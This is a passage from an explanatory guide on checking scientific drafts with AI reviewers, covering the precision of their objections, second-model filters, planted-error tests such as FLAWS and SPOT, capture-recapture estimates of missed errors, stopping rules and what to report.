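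*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order in which experts and AI give their answers. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. In one arrangement they saw the AI's findings from the start, and in the other they first recorded a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

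Answering first therefore made people more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. That is acceptable in a red-team pass, because the author wants a second opinion and can compare it with the draft afterward. It would be less acceptable if the expert's first answer automatically replaced the AI's.

In their October 2026 paper, Heidari and Mohseni recommend that researchers form their own interpretation before consulting AI for alternatives. They cite the mammography experiment, but their main reason is that a researcher who starts with the AI's reading skips the work through which people come to understand a result. That reason would hold even if the AI were always right. They present the order as good practice, not a rule, because nobody can observe what a researcher did first. Colleagues can instead test whether the author can defend the interpretation without AI.

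The climate report shows how hard it is to detect anchoring afterward. Gemini wrote the first outline and the first version of every section, and the scientists kept most of its text. They may have kept it because it was good, or because accepting a finished paragraph is easier than replacing it. The study by Buck and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because it had no comparison group that wrote without a draft.

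### Briefing the expert

The following brief applies these findings to a red-team pass. No one has tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose someone outside the project.** If the claim is that something is new, ask a person from a group that works on the same system, since that group may hold unpublished results.
2. **Send the results first.** As with an AI reviewer, ask for a short written interpretation before sending the draft.
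3. **Then send one claim to refute.** "Seaweed extract protects crops against drought" is a better assignment than the whole discussion section.
4. **Ask what the files can't answer.** Is this the version of the question that people in the field care about? Who else has worked on it? Which control would a skeptical colleague expect to see?
5. **Hold back opinions.** Leave out the same things as in a fresh session, including earlier reviews. After replying, the expert can look at the AI reviewers' objections and refute bad ones, as experts have done for astrophysics papers.
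6. **Ask what the expert did not check.** A statistician who approves the analysis may not have considered whether wet leaves could explain the result.

Few experts will read every claim this closely. In peer review, Heidari and Mohseni would leave mechanical checks of statistics, code and references to AI and have a named person evaluate the central argument. For AI-produced findings that nobody yet understands, they would start with those whose failure would have serious consequences or be hard to reverse, and those that many other findings depend on. It makes sense to check the claims in a draft in the same order.

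Within a single paper, experts should spend their time where the evidence conflicts. The climate scientists logged about 34 hours on the six sections of their report, including nearly 15 on whether the currents have already slowed and half an hour on the introduction. An expert with one hour for the seedling paper should spend it on the plain-water group and the missing test on well-watered plants, and let a program find the 31%.

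## Deciding which objections are right

Even a good reviewer's objections may be mostly wrong. Most claims in an ordinary draft are correct, so the reviewer has many more chances to raise a false objection than a true one.

### How a good reviewer produces mostly false objections

Suppose a hypothetical draft has 100 claims, of which 5 are wrong. The reviewer finds 3 of the errors (60%) but also challenges 9 or 10 of the 95 correct claims (10%), so the author gets about 12 objections, of which only 3 are right.

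The general formula is:

precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Here b is the share of claims that are wrong (the base rate), d is the detection rate, and f is the share of correct claims that the reviewer challenges. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Case | True objections | False objections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3 | 9.5 | 24% |
| The reviewer finds 96% of the errors | 4.8 | 9.5 | 34% |
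| The reviewer challenges only 2% of correct claims | 3 | 1.9 | 61% |
| The draft has 20 wrong claims instead of 5 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

Even a very high detection rate gives an author little help in deciding which objections are right, because it doesn't measure how many false objections came with the true ones. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint in which Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and his colleagues gave 15 language models the papers with planted errors that BMJ reviewers had read in 2008. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers had found 27%.

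The 10% in the example is also a different quantity from the false-alarm rates in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which are percentages of the objections rather than of the correct claims. Those rates were highest for objections to mathematics.

The share of objections that are right falls as the draft improves. If the author corrects 3 of the 5 errors and the same reviewer performs equally well on the new version, it will raise about 1 true objection and 10 false ones. In practice the reviewer will probably do worse, because the remaining errors are the ones it missed the first time. This is one reason extra rounds of review mostly add false alarms.

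### 872 alleged errors in astrophysics

In November 2026 the physicist and entrepreneur Casey Handmer publicized an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) replied that many of these were the AI's errors, not the astrophysicists'. Durrett, a computer scientist, relied on Paul Torrey of the University of Virginia for the astrophysics. Torrey examined a few of the objections to papers he already knew.

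Durrett's first complaint is that Handmer's announcement makes the 872 alleged major errors look rare by mentioning 50,000 audited papers. Claude checked only 659 papers in detail, so it alleged about 1.3 major errors per paper. The screening of the 50,000 looked only for things like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and it found very little.

The first objection is about a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on how galaxies of different masses came to contain different amounts of heavy elements. Astronomers use a conversion called a calibration to estimate those amounts from a galaxy's light, and different calibrations give different answers. Claude objected that the paper's simulations match the observations only because the comparison mixes calibrations for galaxies at different distances, which we see at different times in cosmic history.

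Torrey thought the paper's claim of a match was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. He found Claude's proposed correction worse. It was barely readable and relied on one calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each calibration has known uncertainties. Torrey also co-wrote one of the papers that criticize the 2015 claim, so he had no obvious reason to go easy on it. He and Claude noticed much the same weakness, but Claude presented a disagreement about emphasis as a major error.

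The fourth objection concerns a method that Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues described in 2018 for distributing an exploding star's momentum to the surrounding gas in a simulation. They claimed that the method conserves momentum exactly, meaning that pushes in opposite directions cancel. Claude objected that the method boosts the push on each neighboring parcel of gas separately, which would spoil the cancellation.

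The objection is plausible, but it holds only if the method boosts the pushes on opposite sides by different amounts and no other step compensates. For example, if two parcels on opposite sides receive pushes of +10 and −10, and the method boosts the first by 50% and the second by 20%, the total without a compensating step is +3 instead of zero. A reviewer who reads only one equation can easily misread a method that spans several. To check the objection, someone has to follow the whole procedure for a small case and add up the pushes.

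Torrey did not choose his examples at random, so they can't show what share of the 872 objections are false. To estimate that share, Handmer could have had specialists judge a random sample before he announced the total.

*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) shows a more cautious way to publish such a list. The researchers had AI agents try to reproduce 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, and they state that the resulting observations are not claims of error. Some came from faulty text extraction, some from missing supplementary files, and some from methods the papers left ambiguous. Each item went through two rounds with a model and a human review, and the researchers marked those they could not confirm.

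An audit in economics at least separated errors from disagreements. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous AI-assisted check of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality figure in debates about taxing wealth. The auditors listed 147 serious problems, classed 94 as contested choices and 53 as defects, and conceded that none of them overturned a paper's core result outright. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job", released six days before a vote on a wealth tax in California. The auditors did not publish their code or data, so outsiders could not easily check the 53 defects.

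### Filtering objections with a second model

A second model can remove some false objections before a person sees them. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that does this. One session of OpenAI's GPT-5 reads a published paper on AI and lists possible mistakes. Another GPT-5 session examines each one, discards those it considers false, and marks those that could change a result or mislead a reader. Both have instructions to report only mistakes with a clear right answer and to ignore matters of judgment, such as the design of an experiment.

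To measure precision, the researchers read all 316 objections to 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. They confirmed 263 of the objections, or 83.2%. To measure detection, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers and ran the checker three times on each copy. It found 60.0% of the errors on average, from 54% of wrong cross-references to 67% of mathematical errors.

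The detection rate is the same as in the illustrative example, but the precision is more than three times as high. The checker avoids questions of emphasis, such as the one that produced the first astrophysics objection. The papers also seem to contain many small mistakes, and a high base rate raises precision. But the 83.2% precision is less certain than it looks, because the people who built the checker also judged its objections, and they judged only papers that already seemed to contain a serious mistake.

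The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers. The average rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 for the conference NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 for ICLR. Longer papers do not fully explain the rise, since it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages of the NeurIPS papers. If the checker's 83.2% precision holds across all the papers, about 3.9 of the 4.7 reported mistakes per paper are real.

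Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers judged 86 of the 263 to be potentially serious, and the second model marked 76. Both lists included 62 of the same mistakes, so an author who read only the ones the model marked would have missed 24 that the researchers considered potentially serious.

The published precision describes the whole system, so we can't tell from it how many false objections the second model removed. To see how much such a filter could help, suppose that in the earlier example a second model discards 80% of the false objections and 10% of the true ones. The author then gets about 1.9 false objections and 2.7 true ones, and precision rises from 24% to 59%.

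A filter works best on careless objections, such as those where the first model misquoted the draft, made an arithmetic mistake, or overlooked a definition on another page. The second model has a good chance of noticing these mistakes because it examines one objection at a time. It can't catch errors in the draft that the first model didn't raise, and it lowers the system's detection rate whenever it discards a correct objection.

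A second model asked to judge an objection may repeat the first model's misreading, particularly if both are the same model. In one case the checker, GPT-5, objected that a paper described a dataset as having 30 million pairs when it has about 0.3 million. The objection was correct, but the checker had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training. If GPT-5 had learned the wrong size, a second GPT-5 session could well have accepted a mistaken objection.

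Faulty input can also mislead both models. If text extraction drops a minus sign, for example, both receive the same incorrect equation. A second model's judgment cannot settle a question on which specialists disagree, such as how much weight to give one calibration.

In mathematics, one person can sometimes do the filtering. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. One was in a proof he had long suspected, from a paper he co-wrote in 2023. This is encouraging, but with only five cases, the true precision could be not much above half.

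### Settling each objection

An author should settle each objection by looking at the evidence, and not by how confident the reviewer sounds or how many reviewers raised it. These steps work for objections from models and from people:

1. **Restate it.** Write in one sentence what the draft claims, what the reviewer believes instead, and what would have to change if the reviewer is right. If that proves impossible, ask the reviewer to explain. Torrey complained that one of Claude's corrections was not even a sentence.
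2. **Find the passage.** Read it in the original document and not in extracted text. Then look for a definition, footnote or later section that answers the objection.
3. **Choose a decisive check and run it.** Before looking at the result, decide which outcome would support the objection and which would refute it. The check may be a recalculation, a look at a log, a passage in a cited paper, or a small worked case.
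4. **Record the outcome.** Accept the objection, reject it, or leave it open, and write down the evidence. An objection stays open if nobody can run the check yet.

Suppose a reviewer raises five objections to the seedling paragraph:

| Objection | Decisive check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The 31% does not come from the main experiment | The main experiment's weights show 18% | Accepted |
| The laboratory weighed the plants after three weeks, not four | The main experiment's log shows four weeks; the reviewer had read the pilot's log | Rejected |
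| Plain water worked almost as well as the extract | The weights show gains of 17% and 18% | Accepted |
| Spraying may make seedlings heavier even when they have enough water | The laboratory has not tested well-watered seedlings | Open |
| The paragraph should begin with the species | None, since either order is accurate | Rejected as an error |

The open objection still limits what the draft can claim. The last objection may be good advice, which the author can follow without recording an error.

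A failed replication needs the same treatment, because the mistake may be in the replication. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents rebuilt published finance studies to repeat them under many alternative choices. For 271 papers, the rebuilt estimate did not match the published one closely enough. An auditing agent found more than minor errors in 24 of these rebuilt versions. After corrections, 14 of the 24 matched, so their earlier mismatches were not due to errors in the published papers.

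That study is also a good model for handling unresolved objections. The process ended with 108 serious findings unresolved, which the researchers sorted by what they could affect. Of these, 14 could change an estimate, 33 concerned only statistical inference, such as how certain an estimate is, and 61 concerned diagnostics or documentation. An author with limited time should start with the open objections that could change the main conclusion.

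The drafter can run the checks, but it should not make the final decision because it may accept objections too readily. The agent in Fujimura's system, for example, rejected none of its reviewer's objections. Authors may reject objections too readily because they want to keep their claims. When an author wants to reject an objection to the main claim, a colleague should run the decisive check.

### Revising until the reviewer approves

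A reviewer's approval becomes weaker evidence that a draft is sound if the author keeps revising the draft and sending it back until that same reviewer has no more complaints. Correcting real errors still makes the draft better.

Approval after repeated attempts is weaker evidence that a draft is sound, partly because of chance. Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound drafts and 20% of drafts with a serious fault, and half of all drafts are sound. A draft that passes on the first attempt has an 80% chance of being sound. Now suppose each author can try up to five times, changing the wording but never fixing the fault, and the reviewer's verdicts are independent. Nearly every sound draft eventually passes, but so do 67% of the faulty ones (1 − 0.8⁵), and the chance that an approved draft is sound falls to 60%.

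The other reason is that each round removes only the errors this reviewer can detect, so the reviewer will eventually approve a draft that still contains all the others. This would happen even if the reviewer's verdicts never varied.

In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger reports that many colleagues now run drafts through an AI model before posting them. He also compares two groups of preprints that were searched for counterexamples. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had an error that required reworking a central claim. Among 137 papers from August and September, only two did (1.46%). The papers may really have improved. But if authors and auditors use similar models, some of the decline could mean only that authors have removed the errors those models find, while other errors are as common as before.

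Liu and colleagues examine a related problem across a whole research community, using a mathematical game. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they design to please reviewers, and exploratory research, which reviewers may not recognize as valuable. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on cheap signs of quality. Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that use proxies. The payoffs are:

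author's advantage from acceptance-oriented research = α + βy

reviewer's advantage from proxy assessment = γ + κx

Here α is the author's advantage when every review is careful, and β is how much that advantage changes as proxy reviews spread. Similarly, γ is the reviewer's advantage when all research is exploratory. If acceptance-oriented papers add to reviewers' workload, shortcuts save more time and κ is positive.

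Each group changes its behavior when the other passes a threshold. As an invented example, let α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.6. Authors then gain more from acceptance-oriented research once proxy reviews exceed 40% of the total (0.2/0.5), and reviewers gain more from proxy reviews once acceptance-oriented authors exceed 50% (0.3/0.6). Above both thresholds, each group gives the other more reason to continue, until all the research is acceptance-oriented and all the reviews use proxies. Below both, the same process leads to exploratory research and careful review. If only one threshold is exceeded, the outcome depends on the starting point and on how quickly each group adjusts.

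In the first of these outcomes, a favorable review mostly shows that the authors have learned what reviewers reward. Liu and colleagues present the game as a warning, not a forecast, and it does not model one author revising one draft. But an author who keeps revising for a fixed reviewer has the same incentive, since adding familiar reassurances may win approval with less effort than fixing the reasoning. Liu and colleagues cite research in which rewording papers without changing their content altered AI reviewers' scores. AI reviewers have also accepted fabricated papers.

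In the game, careful audits and rewards for careful reviewing can reverse the cycle, and temporary support can have a lasting effect if it moves the community far enough. A single author can more simply use one reviewer to find objections, check the records to decide which are right, and save a different reviewer for the final version. The second reviewer's approval is more informative because the author has not had a chance to adapt the text to that reviewer.

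## Estimating what the review missed and reporting it

An author who gets a clean report from a final reviewer still doesn't know how many errors remain. The draft may be sound, or the reviewer may miss most errors in drafts of this kind. To find out, the author can plant a known number of errors and count how many the reviewer finds. The author can also estimate the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviews, but that estimate is usually too low.

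### Planting errors in a copy of the draft

1. **Copy the draft and everything the reviewer will receive.** Mark the copy clearly, so that nobody submits it by accident.
2. **Choose errors that would matter in this paper.** The table below adapts several kinds that Alharbi planted and adds an omission.
3. **Leave the evidence against each error in place.** If the draft now gives 28% for the main experiment, its weights must still show 18%.
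4. **Write the answer key first.** For each error, note what an objection has to say to count as a detection. An objection in the right place isn't enough. Song's scoring program could credit a reviewer for naming the right line even if the objection was about something else.
5. **Run the review unchanged.** Use the same model, instructions, files and tools as for the real draft, and don't mention the test.
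6. **Count the detections by kind of error**, and note how many objections the reviewer raised in total.

| Kind of error | Correct text | Planted version |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | The extract group weighed 18% more than the unsprayed group | The extract group weighed 28% more |
| Invalid statistic | The extract and plain-water groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.64) | The two groups differed significantly (p = 0.64) |
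| Strengthened claim | The extract did about as well as plain water | The extract clearly outperformed plain water |
| Reversed trend | Sprayed seedlings weighed more than unsprayed ones | Sprayed seedlings weighed less |
| Omission | Seedlings sprayed with plain water gained 17% | The sentence is missing |

Even a small test can expose a serious weakness. In one described in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of information that people had extracted from documents, then asked a language model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates. It missed two swapped columns and swapped rows, which left 40 cells with wrong contents. It also cited page numbers in support of those cells, which would have made the check seem thorough to an author who saw only the page numbers.

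Suppose the review of the seedling paper finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If the same review found 6 real errors in the original draft, there were probably about 10 in total (6/0.6), of which it missed about 4. But because 20 errors is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to 81%. The number of missed errors could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 11, even before allowing for chance in how many real errors the review found. Results also vary between runs, so the test is worth running several times.

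*Auditing the Judge* (2026), which is about choosing which of a language model's answers to check, gives a formula for the share of errors among the answers that nobody checks. Applied to the claims in a draft, it is:

share of unchallenged claims that are wrong = w × (1 − d) / (1 − b)

Here w is the share of all claims that are wrong, d is the detection rate, and b is the share of claims that the reviewer challenges. If a draft has 100 claims, 5 of them wrong, and the reviewer challenges 12, including 3 of the wrong ones, then 0.05 × 0.4 / 0.88 ≈ 2.3% of the unchallenged claims are wrong (2 of 88). If a second draft of 100 claims has 20 wrong ones and the reviewer challenges 20 claims, including 12 of the wrong ones, the figure is 10% (8 of 80). The detection rate is 60% for both drafts, but the second is much less safe to publish.

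### How FLAWS plants and scores errors

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, automated error planting and scoring for 713 test cases, each a paper with one planted error. They started with 623 papers from the machine-learning conference ICML. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 separately listed each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, changed the text in a way that undermined it.

The same models then filtered the errors they had created. In a new session, the model discarded changes that were invalid or too easy to spot. In another, it received the altered paper and tried to find the error, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. Only 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 32% of Gemini's 4,025 survived all the steps, including conversion to PDF. The benchmark uses one surviving error per paper from each model's set, which gives 448 cases with Gemini's errors and 265 with GPT-5's.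 Some papers appear in both sets.

The reviewer received the PDF and could return up to ten passages, most serious first. An error counted as detected if a returned passage was similar enough in wording to the altered text, or if a language model judged that the passage identified the error. Three researchers checked a sample of the results. The two people assigned to a case agreed in 253 cases, and the automatic scoring matched them in 246 of those. People also judged 110 of 118 planted errors to be valid.

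GPT-5 did best, but the ten passages it returned included the planted error in only 39.1% of cases. The error was among its first three passages in 19.2% of cases and was its first passage in 9.0%. A detection rate therefore means little unless the number of objections is also reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the error in 19.8% of cases, but it typically returned only four passages.

These results are from 2025, and there appear to be no published FLAWS scores for newer models. GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview found 71.6% of the errors planted by Nguyen and colleagues, and six models together found 83.3%. The two tests are too different to show how much models have improved, particularly because FLAWS excludes errors that can be found by the model that planted them.

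The filter also shows that a model can miss an error on one attempt and find it on another. In the final test, GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors that it had planted and then failed to find during filtering. The final test used PDFs and more lenient scoring, which explains some of the difference, but Xi and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the filter would have removed more errors.

### The errors a planting model leaves out

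A model that plants errors will rarely plant a kind it doesn't recognize as an error. For example, if it treats "control" as meaning only the unsprayed plants, it has no reason to plant an error by deleting the plain-water group. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding can therefore still score well on the planted errors.

A second model that checks the planted errors can make this worse. In the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash Preview proposed errors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 discarded those it did not consider real. Claude would presumably have discarded a change if it failed to understand why the change was wrong. The researchers checked 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors at all. This shows that most of the errors are real, but not that they resemble the ones experts care about most. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the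 detection rates may be too high for this reason.

The FLAWS filter selects errors that the planting model missed when reading the paper, but that model still had to generate each one first, so the filter doesn't solve the problem.

An author can reduce this bias by asking a colleague to plant some of the errors, especially omissions and faulty comparisons. Reusing real mistakes is even better. Whenever someone finds an error that a review missed, the author can save the faulty passage with its records and add it to the next test. A laboratory that does this for a year will have a small collection of errors that its drafters make and its reviewers miss.

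### Errors that authors had to correct

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 naturally occurring errors in 83 papers. Of these errors, 59 led to published corrections and 32 to retractions. The researchers searched PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and a collection of withdrawn preprints. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it and a reader could identify it from the paper alone.

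The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors on average, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a listed error. The second figure may slightly understate its precision, because any objection not on the list counted as false. But when experts examined the objections to two of the papers, they found only one real error that the list had missed.

Detection rates differ widely between kinds of error, which the overall rate doesn't show. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures. An author therefore can't apply a published detection rate to a draft with a different mix of errors.

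Natural errors avoid the planting model's bias but introduce a different one. SPOT contains only errors that someone noticed and the authors admitted, so errors that everyone overlooks are missing from it too. It also leaves out errors that a reader could find only with outside data or code, such as a number from the wrong run. Only 2 of its 91 errors fall into the category that covers missing controls and misreported protocols.

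### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tests a review system on part of SPOT. The system divides a paper into thematic segments and gives the harder ones more computing time. Separate agents review each segment with access to the whole paper. A final agent then combines their reports and uses Google Search to check for invented papers or theorems.

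The test covered only errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science: 29 errors in 26 papers. Jayaram and colleagues list these three results together:

| Method | Errors in the test | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in the original SPOT study (o3) | All 91 | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | The 29 selected errors | 55.2% |
| Paper Assistant Tool with Gemini 3.1 Pro | The 29 selected errors | 89.7% |

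The first row is not directly comparable with the rest. Son and colleagues' 21.1% covers every field and kind of error, including the duplicated figures that o3 never found. The 62.6% that o3 reached on equations and proofs is a closer comparison, but it took four runs and includes papers from other fields. SPOT also required the reviewer to identify both the error and its location, while the newer test accepted any logically equivalent description. Jayaram and colleagues say that, because of this grading difference, their numbers are not directly comparable with SPOT's.

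The other two rows are a fair comparison because both methods used the same model, errors and grading, and one of the researchers checked every grade. The tool found 26 of the 29 errors and the single call found 16. But with so few errors, the 95% confidence interval for the tool's detection rate runs from about 73% to 98%.

This selection probably overstates how well both methods review scientific interpretations. The tool specializes in proofs, and a model can check a proof without laboratory records. The withdrawal notices and PubPeer comments are also public, so a 2026 model may have been trained on some of them, and a tool with web search could find them. But the selection may also understate what the methods can do, because the papers' authors had already missed these errors, and a new draft probably contains errors that are easier to find.

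Before the submission deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, authors could have an earlier version of the tool review their papers. It used Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. A survey received 124 responses from STOC authors and 733 from ICML authors:

| Response | STOC | ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Found the feedback mostly or very helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
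| Found the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Learned of a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

The review also led 31% of the ICML respondents to run new experiments. One STOC author, Vijay Vazirani, said the tool had found "a subtle though fatal bug in my algorithm". Authors also complained that it sometimes rejected correct proofs. Most respondents evidently thought the useful objections were worth the time they spent on the false ones, although authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer. The survey can't show how many errors the tool missed, since the authors didn't know about those either.

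### Estimating the total from two reviews

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture–recapture. The mathematician George Pólya proposed the same calculation for two proofreaders in 1975, according to Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If the first reviewer finds n1 errors, the second finds n2, and m are the same, the estimated total is:

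N = n1·n2 / m

The second reviewer found m of the n1 errors that the first reviewer found, a detection rate of m/n1. If the second reviewer found all the other errors at the same rate, the total number of errors is n2, the number the second reviewer found, divided by m/n1.

Klazar proves that the estimate is usually close when each proofreader has a fixed chance of noticing each error and all these chances are independent. But the theorem is informative only when there are many errors. For two proofreaders who each find half of them, the text must contain more than about 500. The estimate may still be good when there are fewer, but the theorem doesn't show it.

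Independence is the larger problem. In the first run of Song's cross-model experiment, the two reviewers found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common:

N = 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102

Song had planted 150 errors. The two reviewers found 85 different errors between them and missed 65, but the estimate implied that they had missed only about 17. The reviews were therefore 57% complete, compared with 83% by the estimate.

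The estimate is too low because the reviewers tended to find the same errors. GPT-5.4 found 35 of the 56 errors Claude found, or 62.5%, and the formula uses that rate for all the errors, but GPT-5.4 found only 43% of the total. With independent reviewers, the expected overlap would be about 24 errors, and the formula would give the correct total of 150.

This mistake is easy to overlook, because the usual margin of error doesn't include it. The standard error is:

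√(n1·n2·(n1 − m)·(n2 − m) / m³) ≈ 7

That gives a 95% interval of roughly 88 to 116, well below the true total. The interval accounts for chance but assumes independence.

In general, if the reviewers' detection rates are rA and rB, and the share of errors that both find exceeds rA·rB by C, the formula gives:

estimated total = true total × rA·rB / (rA·rB + C)

In Song's data, rA·rB is 0.159 and C is 0.074, so the estimate is about 68% of the true total. The more the reviewers agree, the lower the estimate. If they find exactly the same errors, n1, n2 and m are equal, and the formula gives zero missed errors. Two sessions of the same model with the same blind spot could produce that result even when many errors remain in the draft.

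The estimate can also be too high. Suppose a draft has 20 wrong numbers and 20 bad citations. One reviewer finds 16 of the numbers and 2 of the citations, and the other finds 2 of the numbers and 16 of the citations. Only about 3 errors would be on both reviewers' lists, so the formula would give about 100 errors instead of 40. It makes more sense to estimate one kind of error at a time, with reviewers who have the same task.

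An author should count only confirmed errors, because false alarms that only one reviewer raises inflate the estimated total. When two similar reviewers have read the same draft, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate that 17 errors remain then means the draft needs more work, but an estimate of zero is only weak evidence that no errors remain.

### When to stop

An author should decide when to stop before the first review, since it is tempting to stop at the first favorable one. The following rule combines the checks described so far. No one has tested it as a whole. Stop when all four conditions hold:

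1. Someone has compared every number, citation and conclusion in the draft with its source.
2. Every objection has an outcome, and the draft's claims stay within what the open objections allow.
3. The review found at least a chosen share, such as 80%, of the planted errors of each serious kind. If it fell short on one kind, a person has checked the draft for that kind by hand.
4. A reviewer who is new to the draft has read the final version and raised no serious objection that the author could confirm.

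If the fourth condition fails twice, another round is unlikely to be the best remedy. The author should narrow the main claim or ask an expert to examine the reasoning.

The author has to judge which objections are serious, because reviewers' severity labels are unreliable. In Song's experiment, the outside models labeled 70% of their correct objections and 55% of their false alarms "major" or "critical".

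One clean report is weak evidence by itself. GPT-5.4 found only 31% of the errors that Claude had missed. If the first review misses one serious error, a second reviewer with the same 31% chance of finding it has a 69% chance of missing it too.

Whether another review is worthwhile depends on how much harm the remaining errors could do. Suppose about 4 errors remain and the next reviewer will find 31% of them, or about 1.2. If the reviewer also raises 10 false objections that take 15 minutes each to check, the author spends about two hours on false objections for each real error found. That time is well spent if patients will rely on the claim, but it may be too much for an internal progress report.

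### What to report

To judge an AI review, readers need to know which model did the checking, because a new version can behave differently from the old one. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that GPT-5.4 matched fewer of the benchmark's expected criticisms than the older GPT-5.2 (27% against 32%), although its precision was higher (94% against 89%). An author who changes models therefore has to repeat the planted-error test.

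The author should save the instructions and raw outputs during the review, because they may be impossible to reconstruct later. Song has no raw outputs for the same-model reviews, and nobody can now verify some of those reviews. Even for the outside models, Song recorded the model requested but not the version the company supplied. Song did keep lists of the planted errors that each review found, so other researchers can ask for them and recompute the overlaps.

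A report should also give the outcome of every objection and the measured detection rate, along with the number of planted errors and who planted them. It should state what a person checked and what nobody checked. For the seedling paper, an invented statement might read:

> Model A (version 4.2) drafted the discussion from our records. Model B (version 2.1) reviewed it on October 8 in a new conversation, with access to the draft, our original plan, all the run records and the cited papers, but not the drafting conversation. Model B raised 16 objections, of which we accepted 6, rejected 9 and left 1 open. We have not tested spraying on well-watered seedlings, so we do not claim that it protects plants from drought. To estimate what the review missed, a colleague planted 20 errors in a copy of the draft. With the same instructions and files, Model B found 12: all 5 wrong numbers, 3 of 5 unsupported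 citations, 3 of 5 overclaims and 1 of 5 omissions. It also raised 14 other objections. Because it fell short of our 80% threshold on citations, overclaims and omissions, one of us read every cited paper and compared every conclusion with the full results by hand. Model C (version 1.3) reviewed the final text without seeing the earlier reviews and raised 5 objections, all of which we rejected. A plant physiologist from outside the project tried to refute the main claim and could not, but she did not check the statistics. The supplement contains the instructions, the raw outputs, the planted errors and our reason for each decision.
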